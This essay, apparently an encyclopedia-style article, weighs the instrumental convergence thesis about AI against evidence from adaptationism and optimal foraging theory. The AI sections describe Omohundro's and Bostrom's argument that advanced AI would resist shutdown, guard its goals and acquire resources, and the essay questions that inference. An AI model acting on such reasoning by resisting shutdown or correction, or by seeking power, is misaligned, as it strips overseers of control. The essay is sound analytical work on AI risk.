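# Adaptationism and optimality models in biology as a precedent for claims about convergent AI drives

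## What do the biological and the AI claims say?

Adaptationism is a family of views in evolutionary biology that treat natural selection as the main explanation for the traits of organisms. The instrumental convergence thesis is a claim about artificial intelligence (AI) that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Both rely on the inference that something useful in many circumstances is likely to be found. By this reasoning, a biologist expects predators to be fast because speed helps them feed, and a writer on AI expects capable machines to resist shutdown because staying switched on helps them with almost any task.

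Biologists have argued over their version of the claim since the nineteenth century and have had many chances to test it on organisms. The best-known statements of the AI version date from 2007 and 2012.

### Natural selection, fitness and drift

A trait is any characteristic of an organism, such as the length of a leg, the colour of a shell or a way of courting. Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce become more common over generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells an example of Darwin's, in which wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more pups, which inherit the long legs. Over many generations, long legs become the norm. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin summarised the process in three conditions: individuals differ, the differences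 affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. If leg length were not inherited, long-legged wolves would still catch more prey, but the next generation would not have longer legs.

Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations, compared with that of others in its population. Because fitness depends on expected rather than actual offspring, a long-legged wolf can have high fitness even if lightning kills it before it breeds.

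Parents hand on traits largely through genes, and a gene often exists in more than one version; these versions are gene variants, or alleles. Wolves carry two copies of most genes. Suppose that variant *A* lengthens the legs and variant *a* does not. Let *p* be the share of *A* among all the copies in the population, and *q* the share of *a*. In the simplest textbook model, which leaves chance out, the share of *A* in the next generation is

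$$p' = p \times \frac{p\,w_2 + q\,w_1}{\bar{w}}$$

where $w_2$, $w_1$ and $w_0$ are the fitnesses of wolves with two copies of *A*, one copy and none, and $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness of all the wolves, $p^2 w_2 + 2pq\,w_1 + q^2 w_0$. Put in some invented numbers: fitnesses of 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00, and *A* at exactly half. Then *p′* comes to 0.512. A ten per cent advantage moves the variant by a little over one percentage point in a generation, and it goes on rising until *a* has gone.

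Real populations are finite, so the frequency of gene variants also changes by chance, which is called genetic drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates this with a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. Colour doesn't affect which balls are drawn, but a small draw may have a different mix of colours from the urn, while a large one will have nearly the same mix. If *A* and *a* in the wolf example were equally good and equally common, and only five pups made up the next generation, their ten gene copies would typically miss an even split by about 16 percentage points in one direction or the other. With five thousand pups, the typical miss would be half a point. So in a tiny population chance can easily outweigh the one-point push from selection described above, but in a large one it mostly can't, especially since selection pushes the same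 way every time. In a small population, a useless variant can spread to every member by luck, and a useful one can vanish.

The two processes are hard to tell apart in the field. Since the 1950s biologists have disputed why yellow shells are most common in some populations of the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* and pink or brown ones in others. Each colour may suit its surroundings, or drift alone may have made the populations differ.

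An adaptation is a trait that exists because natural selection favoured it for some effect it had, so calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its history. If long legs had spread through a wolf pack by drift, they would carry the wolves just as fast, but they would not be an adaptation. Nor would a feature that was only a by-product of something else, a possibility that Stephen Jay Gould and Lewontin urged biologists to consider in their 1979 "spandrels" paper.

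### Three kinds of adaptationism

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, argued that the debate over adaptationism had dragged on partly because people confused three questions: how much of the living world consists of adaptations, whether adaptations are what biologists ought to care about, and whether biologists should look for adaptations first.

*Empirical adaptationism* is the claim that natural selection is powerful and acts everywhere, that few constraints limit the variation it works on, and that one can largely predict and explain how evolution turns out by considering selection alone. *Explanatory adaptationism* is the claim that the big question in biology is why organisms appear designed and fit their surroundings, and that selection is the answer. *Methodological adaptationism* is the advice that biologists do best to study an organism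 by looking for adaptation and good design.

None of these implies any other, and Godfrey-Smith illustrates this mainly with Richard Dawkins. According to the neutral theory of the geneticist Motoo Kimura, most genetic variation at the molecular level comes from mutation and drift rather than selection. If Kimura is right, empirical adaptationism fails for a very large share of evolutionary change. Dawkins can accept this, because the neutral theory is not meant to explain eyes or wings. Even if selection accounted for only one per cent of molecular change, that one per cent would be what matters to someone who wants to know why organisms look designed. Godfrey-Smith offers this reading of Dawkins as a conjecture, and adds that Dawkins sometimes slips into bolder claims about how much of nature selection has shaped.

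Other combinations of these views also occur. In a 1966 book, George Williams championed explanation by selection but treated adaptation as a burdensome concept that biologists should invoke only when they must. His position is perhaps empirical adaptationism without the methodological kind. Ernst Mayr held nearly the opposite position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* counts him among the biologists who accept the explanatory and methodological views and explicitly reject the empirical one. This position is consistent because a researcher can assume that a trait is the best available, work out what the best would look like, and then use any mismatch with the actual trait as a clue to what else shaped it.

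Only the empirical view can be tested fairly directly on organisms. It also comes in degrees, and it can hold in one area and fail in another. Many who defend it for leg length concede that it does badly for DNA and protein sequences. Godfrey-Smith warns that biologists may pick traits they already have reason to think are likely adaptations, find that adaptive explanations work well for them, and wrongly conclude that such explanations work for biology in general.

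The philosopher Rose Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, accepts that the three views are logically independent but denies that anyone can justify them separately. In the wolf example, selection may fully explain why wolves have long legs rather than the short ones some of their ancestors had. But it cannot explain why they have long legs rather than some form of limb that a wolf embryo could not grow, because that limb never existed for selection to act on. Anyone who says without qualification that selection explains the legs has decided that the contest among available variants is what matters and that the limits on variation are background. Novick argues that this decision is explanatory adaptationism.

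This seems right as a criticism of the sweeping version, but it doesn't refute a more modest empirical claim, that the fittest of the variants a population actually had usually prevailed. Novick thinks this claim is too weak to be called adaptationism, because a biologist who cares mainly about the limits on variation could also accept it. Researchers can still test it trait by trait, and it is the closest biological analogue of a prediction about what AI systems will do.

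### The instrumental convergence thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argues that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. The paper, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will share several drives, which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

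In a talk on the paper, which he later published as a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained each drive using the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't win games once it is switched off, so it will act to prevent that. More space, time, matter and energy would help it play, so it will try to get them, with no built-in concern for whom it hurts. If someone rewrote its goal, its future self would work for something other than chess, so it will guard the goal. It will also try to improve itself, since a better algorithm would help it in every later game. And it will try to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive round in circles for ever, wasting fuel. A system that inspects its own workings has a reason to remove such loops. In the limit, Omohundro argued, it will behave like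 the rational agent of economics, which maximises the expected value of a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes).

He allowed for exceptions. For instance, a system might change its own goals so that it would take revenge even at a loss to itself, and let others see the change, if this would deter attackers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its current name and standard wording. Bostrom starts from a separate claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, we can infer little about a machine's final goal from how intelligent it is. The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to recover some predictability. Bostrom writes that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and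 a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five, which match the earlier list fairly well, though only loosely in the rows on ability and technology.

| Concerned with | Omohundro | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Goals | Protecting the utility function, and the system's measure of it, from tampering | Goal-content integrity |
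| Ability | Self-modelling, self-improvement, clear goals, economic rationality | Cognitive enhancement |
| Technology | Efficient use of resources | Technological perfection |
| Resources | Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition |

The two authors differ over the word "drive". Omohundro likes to compare these tendencies to human or animal drives, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) repeats the comparison. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so.

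Bostrom adds further conditions. A program that can make exact copies of itself may care little about losing any one copy. An agent with reliable advisers may have no use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom's animal example here is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain. An agent that arrives after its competitors have taken all the resources may find nothing worth acquiring. Even where the thesis holds, an observer can use it to predict which means an agent will seek, but not the particular actions it will take to get them.

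### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's sentence joins two claims with the word "implying". David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, pulls them apart. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of an agent's achieving its goal, for many goals and many situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad's illustration is money. It would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization takes goals one at a time. Goal Pursuit is about whole agents, which may have several goals and may refuse to sacrifice the rest to one of them. (Thorstad goes on to argue that predictions of catastrophe need a stronger claim still.)

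It is easy to slip from the claim that self-protection would be useful to an AI to the claim that the AI will protect itself. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that if your goal is good chess, and you play none when switched off, "then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". This is hard to dispute as advice, but predicting that a chess robot will resist shutdown requires further premises. The robot must work towards goals in a sustained way, not merely produce good moves on request. It must represent the fact that shutdown would end its games, and have some way of preventing shutdown whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Nothing else in its makeup may outweigh the gain. Bostrom covers part of this by holding that a more intelligent agent is more likely, other things being equal, to recognise what would serve its goals, and Omohundro's definition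 of a drive allows for designers who deliberately counteract it. But evidence that survival is useful does not support these extra premises. Thorstad notes that several later writers define instrumental convergence by usefulness alone, which makes the gap even easier to overlook.

Biology has a similar gap between a trait being useful and a species having it. Even if longer legs would help wolves, wolves will evolve them only if the variant arises, offspring inherit it, its advantages outweigh its disadvantages, and it is not lost by chance while rare. Godfrey-Smith, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, observes that a gene's potential advantage does not make it any more likely to arise.

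Biology can serve as a precedent here, though facts about animals don't settle how a machine will behave. For generations, biologists inferred that organisms had certain traits because those traits would be useful. They then took measurements, ran experiments, compared related species and argued about what would count as a failure. Some of the inferences held up, others needed conditions that nobody had stated at the outset, and biologists dropped some altogether. Survival, for example, looks about as useful as a trait can be, yet most animals age, and some die in the course of breeding. The record shows what biologists needed to establish that a useful trait was actually present, and which kinds of evidence turned out to be weak.

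Using the record in this way does not require AI systems to evolve by natural selection. Some people expect them to, but that is a separate, causal claim. It requires variation, inheritance and unequal copying among the systems, which the instrumental convergence thesis does not. Bostrom contrasts artificial minds with an imaginary intelligent alien that evolved. The alien might well care about food, injury and offspring, as evolved creatures tend to, but an artificial mind need not care about such things for their own sake. Its one final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. It would still have a reason to survive, because surviving would let it continue counting.

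Omohundro compares the two processes and thinks the pressure on AI systems is stronger. When an animal behaves irrationally, competing species can exploit the behaviour, and selection then tends to remove it. This process removes only weaknesses that competitors already exploit. A machine that examines its own design could look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet and repair them if the repair takes few enough resources.

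## How does an optimality model make a prediction?

An optimality model predicts a trait by finding which of the available options gives the highest fitness, or the highest value of a stand-in that is easier to measure. For example, longer legs may help a wolf catch prey, but beyond some length the bones presumably break more easily and the body needs more food. To find the best length, a biologist has to compare these gains and losses on a single scale.

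Many of these models are about food. Few things look more useful to an animal, yet even the simplest model of feeding predicts that animals will not collect as much of it as they can.

### The parts of a model

The British biologist John Maynard Smith described the parts of an optimality model in a 1978 review and returned to the subject with Geoff Parker in 1990. A modeller has to state which options the organism has, what quantity the best option maximises, what constraints apply, and how offspring inherit the trait.

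Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, uses the example of a hummingbird drinking nectar. The bird drinks quickly at a fresh flower, then more slowly as the nectar runs low. Its options are the lengths of time it could stay before flying to the next flower. The constraints include how fast it can drink and how long the flight takes. If the modeller gets a constraint wrong, for example by assuming the bird can drink faster than its tongue allows, the model may predict behaviour that no real bird could manage.

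Ideally, the quantity to maximise would be fitness. But Pyke finds it hard to imagine an experiment in which someone makes birds stay for different times and then counts their offspring, so modellers generally use a substitute, called a currency. For feeding animals the usual currency is the net rate of energy intake, which is energy gained minus energy spent, per unit of time. Pyke thinks this currency is quite reasonable for a nectar feeder that is doing little else and is in no danger, since nectar is essentially an energy source. It is much less reasonable for an animal whose foods differ in nutrients or contain toxins, or one that predators may catch while it eats.

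Models of behaviour mostly assume a simple form of inheritance, in which offspring do what their parents did. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, base any explanation of this type on the three conditions that Lewontin listed for natural selection and a fourth, that the animal's ancestors faced a similar situation. They acknowledge that selection does not always maximise fitness, even when all four conditions hold.

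Biologists also don't expect animals to do the modeller's calculations. An animal is more likely to follow a rule of thumb that works well enough in the conditions its ancestors lived in. Birds deciding which eggs to incubate often prefer the largest, which probably serves them well in the wild. In experiments, the same rule can lead them to sit on objects far too big to be eggs. So a model that correctly predicts behaviour in the wild may fail in a laboratory only because conditions there differ from those in which the rule evolved.

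Maynard Smith held that modellers assume animals are optimal and test the rest of the model. For the hummingbird, they test the guesses that energy per minute is what the birds maximize and that the constraints are about right. If the birds leave flowers at a different time than the model predicts, at least one guess is wrong, though the mismatch alone doesn't show which.

### When to leave a food patch

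Eric Charnov worked out the best-known model of feeding in 1973 and published it in 1976. It applies when food comes in patches, such as flowers, bushes or shoals of fish, and the animal's intake slows the longer it stays in a patch.

Let *g*(*t*) be the energy an animal has taken from a patch after *t* minutes there. It rises with time but bends over as the food runs down. Let τ be the time it takes to travel to the next patch. If all the patches are alike, and if travelling costs no more energy per minute than searching does, the animal's overall rate of gain is

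$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{\tau + t}$$

To find the stay that makes this as large as possible, differentiate and set the result to zero:

$$R'(t) = \frac{g'(t)(\tau + t) - g(t)}{(\tau + t)^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{\tau + t}$$

This result is the marginal value theorem. The left side is what the animal would gain from one more minute in this patch, and the right side is its average gain per minute over the whole cycle of travelling and feeding. The animal should stay while the left side is larger and leave when the two are equal.

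Suppose that each patch holds 100 units of energy and that $g(t) = 100t/(t+10)$, so that an animal gets half the energy in the first ten minutes and gains the rest more slowly. Then $g'(t) = 1000/(t+10)^2$. Substituting both into the condition gives $t^2 = 10\tau$, so the best stay is $\sqrt{10\tau}$ minutes. If travel takes ten minutes, the animal should stay ten minutes and leave half the food behind, and if travel takes forty minutes, it should stay twenty minutes and leave a third.

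| Minutes in patch | Energy taken, out of 100 | Energy per minute, travel time 10 | Energy per minute, travel time 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 50 | **2.50** | 1.00 |
| 15 | 60 | 2.40 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 67 | 2.22 | **1.11** |
| 40 | 80 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

This animal seeks only energy and makes no mistakes, yet it leaves a lot of food behind. Taking nine tenths of the food in a patch would be best only if the next patch were 810 minutes away. An observer who judged the animal by the food it left behind might well conclude that it was making little effort to get energy.

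The table also shows that a moderate error reduces the energy rate only slightly. With ten minutes' travel, an animal that stays fifteen minutes instead of the optimal ten loses 4 per cent of its energy rate, and one that stays twenty minutes loses 11 per cent. Selection for exactly the right stay may therefore be fairly weak, and a small advantage from another source could shift the best stay by several minutes.

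Pyke predicts from the model that animals should stay longer in each patch when patches are further apart and leave sooner when the habitat is richer. The second prediction holds when feeding improves elsewhere but not in the current patch. If an animal could average 5 units a minute in the rest of the habitat, it should leave one of the patches described above after about four minutes, with 70 of the 100 units still in it. If every patch instead held twice as much food and yielded it twice as fast, the factor of two would cancel out, and the best stay would still be the square root of 10τ.

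The algebra doesn't require *g* to measure food. *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* mentions applications to animal migration, to clutch size, and to how long a virus should multiply inside a bacterium before bursting it. Parker applied the theorem to mating in flies, though he had to deal with a complication that doesn't arise for an animal feeding alone.

### When the best option depends on what others do

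In the patch model, the best time to leave doesn't depend on when other animals leave. But the best place to feed depends on how many others are already feeding there, and whether to fight over a carcass depends on whether the opponent will fight back. When the best option depends on what others do, modellers look for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly all the animals follow it. W. D. Hamilton had earlier called the idea an "unbeatable strategy", according to CSHL Press's *Phenotypic Evolution*, the notes to a textbook chapter.

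Write *W*(*A*, *B*) for the payoff, in fitness, to an animal that plays *A* against an opponent that plays *B*. Strategy *S* is an ESS if, for every alternative *T*, either

$$W(S,S) > W(T,S)$$

or the two are equal and $W(S,T) > W(T,T)$. While *T* is rare, nearly all opponents play *S*, so the first condition means that *S* does better against them than *T* does. If the two do equally well against *S*, the rare meetings with *T* decide the matter, and *S* must do better in those.

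The standard illustration is the hawk–dove game. Two animals of the same species meet at a food item worth 2 units of fitness. A "dove" displays but retreats if attacked, while a "hawk" fights until it wins or is injured. An injury reduces fitness by 10 units. When two doves meet, each gets the food half the time, for an average of 1. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 10, for an average of −4.

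Neither pure strategy is stable. A rare hawk among doves gets 2 while the doves average 1, so hawks spread. A rare dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks average −4, so doves spread. If a share *p* of contestants play hawk, a hawk averages 2 − 6*p* and a dove averages 1 − *p*, which are equal when *p* = 0.2. The ESS is therefore to fight in one contest out of five. Everyone then averages 0.8, less than the 1 they would average if nobody ever fought. A population can be expected to settle at an ESS, but every member may do worse there than under a strategy that isn't stable.

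In the game, more food is always better for every animal, and an animal that met no rivals would take every item. But when there are rivals, the stable strategy is to give way most of the time, because a fight can do an animal more harm than the food would do it good.

### Dung flies

Yellow dung flies gather at fresh cowpats, where the females lay their eggs. Males arrive first and in much greater numbers. Parker began studying these flies in the 1960s, and Simmons, Parker and Hosken (2020) review the resulting research in *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly*.

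The males have to choose where to wait. In the first twenty minutes, most females arrive on the dropping or 20 to 30 centimetres upwind of it. If every male waited at the best spot, one who moved elsewhere would have fewer rivals and do better. The males spread out in proportion to the arriving females, as expected of a stable distribution, so a male's expected gain is about the same at each place and none would profit by moving. This equality holds for males on average, but at high densities large males dominate the best places and push small ones to poorer places.

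A male who has found a female must also decide how long to copulate. She has nearly always mated before, and his sperm displaces the sperm already there. The last male to mate fertilises about 80 per cent of the eggs on average. The longer he copulates, the more eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds fewer, just as a patch yields less and less food. Meanwhile he is not looking for other females. So the female corresponds to the patch, the eggs he fertilises correspond to the energy, and the time he spends guarding her and then finding another corresponds to the travel time.

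Parker measured the curve by interrupting matings after different times and seeing how many eggs each male fertilised. His first model was an ESS model, since the value of a male's sperm depends on what later males will do, and the observed copulation time fell within the range it predicted. Other males' behaviour affected the payoffs only weakly, so a later version used the marginal value theorem. It predicted that copulation would last 42 minutes, and the flies average about 36.

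That is an error of 14 per cent, which is good for a model of this sort. The flies were unusually easy to model because a male transfers sperm in direct proportion to the time he spends mating, and biologists can estimate his searching and guarding times in the field. The number of eggs fertilised is also a much closer measure of fitness than calories are.

A model might predict a single number correctly by luck, so its extensions matter at least as much. Small males transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to win their next female, so the model predicts that they will copulate for longer, which they do. But the very smallest males stopped well before the original model predicted. It assumed that incoming sperm pushed old sperm directly out of the female's storage organs. Later studies of her anatomy and of isotope-labelled sperm showed that sperm first enters another chamber, and that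 the female's own movements carry it into storage. A simulation with this mechanism and measured values predicted times close to those observed for males of every natural size. The correction was based on evidence about how sperm moves, which was independent of the copulation times the model was supposed to explain.

### Clutch size

In 1947 the ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs from which they can, on average, raise the most surviving young. A parent can bring only so much food to the nest, so the best clutch is intermediate in size. If the parent lays fewer eggs, it raises fewer chicks than it could feed, and if it lays more, the chicks leave the nest underweight and more of them die.

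Great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, offered a good test because biologists have followed them nest by nest for decades. In 1987 Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins published results for 1960 to 1982. The birds laid 8.5 eggs per clutch on average, but clutches of twelve produced the most surviving young. The typical great tit apparently laid too few eggs to maximize its number of surviving young.

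Biologists have proposed several repairs, and the one with the widest application is that a large brood costs the parent something. Lack's hypothesis counts the survivors of one clutch. A parent that wears itself out on this year's brood is less likely to breed next year, and selection acts on the lifetime total. Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose that in a clutch of *n* eggs, each has a chance of 0.24 − 0.01*n* of becoming a breeding adult. The expected number of survivors is then

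$$0.24n - 0.01n^2$$

which is highest at twelve eggs. Now suppose that each egg also reduces the parent's expected future offspring by 0.08. The parent's total changes with clutch size as

$$0.24n - 0.01n^2 - 0.08n = 0.16n - 0.01n^2$$

and this is highest at eight. By laying eight eggs instead of twelve, the bird gives up 0.16 of a survivor this year and keeps 0.32 of an offspring for later.

Boyce and Perrins emphasised that conditions vary from year to year. A family line's growth compounds, so one disastrous year can undo several good ones. Suppose a line of birds laying twelve eggs triples in a good year and halves in a bad one, while a line laying eight doubles in a good year and holds steady in a bad one. The line laying twelve has the higher average yearly growth factor, 1.75 against 1.5. But over one good year and one bad year it grows by a factor of 1.5, and the other line by a factor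 of 2. If good and bad years are equally common, the line laying eight therefore grows faster in the long run.

Predation may matter too. Great tits lay about one egg a day, so each extra egg leaves the nest exposed for longer, and a big hungry brood makes more noise for a predator to follow.

Lack may still have been right, and the comparison between nests misleading. The birds that lay twelve eggs may be those with the best territories, and a bird that laid eight might do badly with twelve. Richard Pettifor, Perrins and Robin McCleery tested this at Wytham by moving chicks between nests, and reported in 1988 that parents did best with about the number they had laid. If so, each pair lays the clutch that suits its own circumstances, and most of the puzzle is explained. But parents who receive extra chicks have not had to lay or incubate the extra eggs, so the experiment leaves out part of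 the burden of a larger clutch.

Each of these explanations accounts for birds that lay fewer eggs than the most productive clutch, so the shortfall doesn't show which of them applies, and more than one may. To find out, researchers have to separately measure the harm to the parents, the variation between years or the losses to predators.

### Food, danger and having enough

Feeding models have a similar problem when feeding has a downside other than the time it takes. McNamara and colleagues give the example of a vole under cover that can see food in the open while a hawk may be nearby. Calories and the risk of death have different units, so the researchers convert both into reproductive value, the offspring that an individual can still expect to contribute.

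Let *V*(*x*) be the reproductive value of a vole with energy reserves *x*. If it stays under cover it burns one unit and ends the period with *x* − 1. If it goes out it gains *e* units of food but dies with probability *z*. It should go out if

$$V(x+e-1) - V(x-1) > z\,V(x+e-1)$$

The left side is what the food is worth in future offspring, and the right side is the chance of dying times what the vole would lose by dying.

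The numbers in this example are again invented. The risk of death is 10 per cent, and the food would raise a starving vole's expected future offspring from 1 to 2. That gain of 1 exceeds the expected loss of 0.2 from the risk of death, so the vole should go. For a well-fed vole, the food would raise the number only from 3.8 to 4. This gain of 0.2 is smaller than the expected loss of 0.4, so the vole should stay. When extra reserves help less and less, as McNamara and colleagues think they do in many cases, there is a critical level of reserves above which the animal should leave food alone. This level is lower when the danger is greater.

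In an extreme case, extra food may be worth nothing. A small bird has to end the day with enough reserves to last the night. McNamara and colleagues suggest a rough model in which its reproductive value at dusk is zero if its reserves are below that amount, and a fixed number if they are above it. Such a bird should take risks for food only while its reserves are too low. Pyke also describes models in which the animal minimises its chance of falling short instead of maximising its intake, and notes that the two goals can lead to different predictions.

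Optimality theory supports the claim that an animal should seek more food when the food would add more to its expected offspring than getting it would take away. This gives no general support to the idea that animals should gather all the resources they can. Whether an animal should gather a lot of food depends on how hungry it is, what else it could be doing and which predators are around. Illius et al., in *Evolution of the control of food intake*, say that the usual energy currency has led to notable advances in understanding which foods animals choose and how they use patches, but that relatively few researchers have asked when an animal should stop feeding altogether.

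### How well the feeding models have done

Two early tests gave results in the direction that Charnov's model predicted. In 1974, John Krebs and colleagues put birds in an aviary with artificial food patches and found that the birds spent less time in each patch when the habitat was richer. In 1977, Richard Cowie varied the travel time between patches for great tits and found that they stayed longer in each patch when travel took longer.

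Cowie also compared the actual times with the predicted ones and found that the birds stayed too long. He pointed out that travelling may use more energy than searching, which would lengthen the best stay. In the worked example with ten minutes' travel, an extra cost of 2 units for each minute of travel moves the best stay from ten minutes to fifteen. Once Cowie allowed for the difference, his data agreed well with the predictions. Pyke counts the experiment as a quantitative success. Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, object that Cowie should have measured the birds' costs of travelling and searching by experiment, instead of accepting the better fit. Their objection seems right, because if a modeller adds a cost to account for the birds' long stays, those stays can't also be evidence for the cost.

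A quarter of a century of such tests allowed Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, to look for a pattern. Many studies supported the theorem's qualitative predictions, for example that animals prefer richer patches to poorer ones. The numbers did much worse. Of 26 studies in which Nonacs could compare the observed stay with the best one, 23 deviated from it. In 19 of these the animals mostly stayed too long. They mostly left too early in two, one of them Parker's study of dung flies, and in another two they erred about equally in both directions. (In seven further studies the behaviour didn't fit the theorem either, but Nonacs could not tell which way the animals had erred.)

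If errors were equally likely in either direction, a split as lopsided as 19 to 2 would occur about once in 4,500 tries. This treats the studies as independent, which is a generous assumption because starlings, pigeons and great tits each appear several times. Still, it looks very unlikely that the animals were aiming for the energy-maximising stay and missing at random. Some individual results were close, and in one experiment eleven of twelve starlings stayed exactly as long as predicted. In another, bluegill sunfish overstayed by 4 to 157 per cent.

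Nonacs argues that this is because the theorem leaves out danger and the state of the animal's body. He simulated a forager that could starve or be killed, in a habitat where a predator lay in wait in some patches. The forager had a 10 per cent chance of meeting the predator in its first period in a patch, but under 2 per cent by the tenth, because a patch where it had not yet met one was probably safe. Moving to another patch carried a 5 per cent risk of death, and the forager knew nothing about the patch it moved to. Under these conditions the best strategy was consistently to stay longer than the theorem predicts. The simulated animals also kept their reserves below the maximum they could carry, even though the model did not directly penalize being heavy.

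This could well be why wild animals overstay, but it depends on the predator. One that moves around hunting for feeding animals gives them no such reason to stay, and Nonacs wants future models to distinguish predators that do this from those that don't. His account also doesn't easily explain why laboratory rats overstay, since no predator threatens them. In *Sex differences in patch-leaving foraging decisions in rats* (2023), both males and females stayed longer than would have earned them the most food. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), the best stay was 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long, and the rats overstayed in every condition. Their early visits were near or below the best length, but later visits grew until some were nearly twice that length, so the rats weren't just slowly learning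 when to leave.

The rats may carry a rule of thumb from a more dangerous past, like the birds that sit on giant eggs, but that wouldn't account for the results of *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* (2023). In that study, a large sample of rats stayed too long when travel delays were short and left too early when they were long. They responded to travel time, but less than they should have.

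Outside the laboratory, Thums et al. (2013) tracked southern elephant seals, which dive to feed. How a seal drifts in the water depends on how much fat it carries, so the researchers used drift to judge how well each seal was eating. Where feeding was relatively poor, the seals made longer dives and spent longer at the bottom, which is consistent with the marginal value theorem. This result again supports the theorem's prediction about the direction of the change, rather than its amount.

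A separate family of models predicts which prey an animal will eat and which it will ignore. Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed tests of these models in 2001 and found that they explained at least the basics of what many predators eat, but did less well for predators that hunt moving prey. When prey can run away, a predator's diet depends on what the prey does as well as on what the predator would choose.

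Pyke concludes that fifty years of this work have succeeded with qualitative predictions and less so with quantitative ones. Whether this is good enough depends on what the predictions are for. Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, finds plenty of evidence that animals prefer more food in less time, but asks how accurate a theory of feeding must be before ecologists can use it to build models of whole populations. The evidence is strong that animals respond to the benefits and drawbacks of getting food, but the more specific claim that they maximise their rate of energy intake has mostly failed.

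### The charge that it is all a waste of time

Pierce and Ollason wrote before most of this evidence was available, and they wanted biologists to abandon optimal foraging theory. They ordered their eight criticisms from most to least fundamental and argued each one assuming the earlier ones had failed.

Their deepest objection is that selection acts on an animal's total reproduction, which nobody can divide into separate activities, each with its own quantity to maximise. If eating and watching for predators interfere with each other, there is no reason to expect selection to maximise either. They also argue that animals aren't solutions to problems. Selection has no foresight, and the "problem" the eye solved kept changing as the eye evolved. Even if selection did tend towards an optimum, the environment might change before a population reached it, or the population might lack the necessary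 genetic variation.

The rest of the list is about testing. A biologist who finds that behaviour isn't optimal for one purpose can always suggest another purpose for which it is. Researchers have tested models on animals that plainly violate the assumptions, such as testing models of random search on animals that search systematically. They have looked for agreement with the prediction, which favours bad data because the noisier the measurements, the harder it is to show that they differ from the prediction. When a prediction fails, they add a qualification and keep the theory, much as astronomers once added epicycles to preserve the theory that the planets move in circles round the earth. Pierce and Ollason call the defence that the models at least stimulate research "simply an excuse for failure".

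Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987) replied in the same issue of *Oikos* with *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*. They argued that Pierce and Ollason had attacked a straw man, since modellers have a far more sophisticated view of organisms and constraints than the critics acknowledged. In their view, "fitness" may be a loose word in conversation, but it has a definite technical meaning in any particular model and is rarely if ever circular there. They added that if the most basic assumptions of evolutionary theory are circular, so are those of every other science. They agreed with Pierce and Ollason only on the complaints towards the end of the list, about the practical problems of analysing feeding behaviour.

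The objection about separate activities counts against treating energy intake as something that selection maximises on its own. It is weaker against the vole model, which measures both feeding and safety in offspring. But reproductive value is much harder to measure than calories. McNamara and colleagues say they want general understanding from such models, not detailed quantitative predictions.

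In 1992 the ecologist Ward proposed a rival theory, that animals "satisfice", or settle for whatever is good enough. Nonacs and Dill replied that satisficing is either trivial or a special case of optimal foraging. The small bird at dusk is an example of the special case, since its best option is to get enough food and then stop. Nonacs and Dill also argued that biologists test competing hypotheses about what the animal is maximising and under what limits, rather than optimality itself.

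This defence works only if some of those hypotheses can fail a test. Pierce and Ollason thought that a hypothesis about what behaviour is for could never be tested, because the biologist can redescribe the animal's surroundings until the hypothesis fits. Later studies count against them on this point. The hypothesis that animals maximise their rate of energy gain predicted specifically how long they should stay in a patch, and in 23 of 26 studies the observed times differed from the predictions, mostly in the same direction. Pierce and Ollason's complaint about repairing models has held up better. A model that includes danger and body reserves has more quantities to adjust than Cowie's did, so measuring them in advance matters more.

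## Does natural selection maximize fitness?

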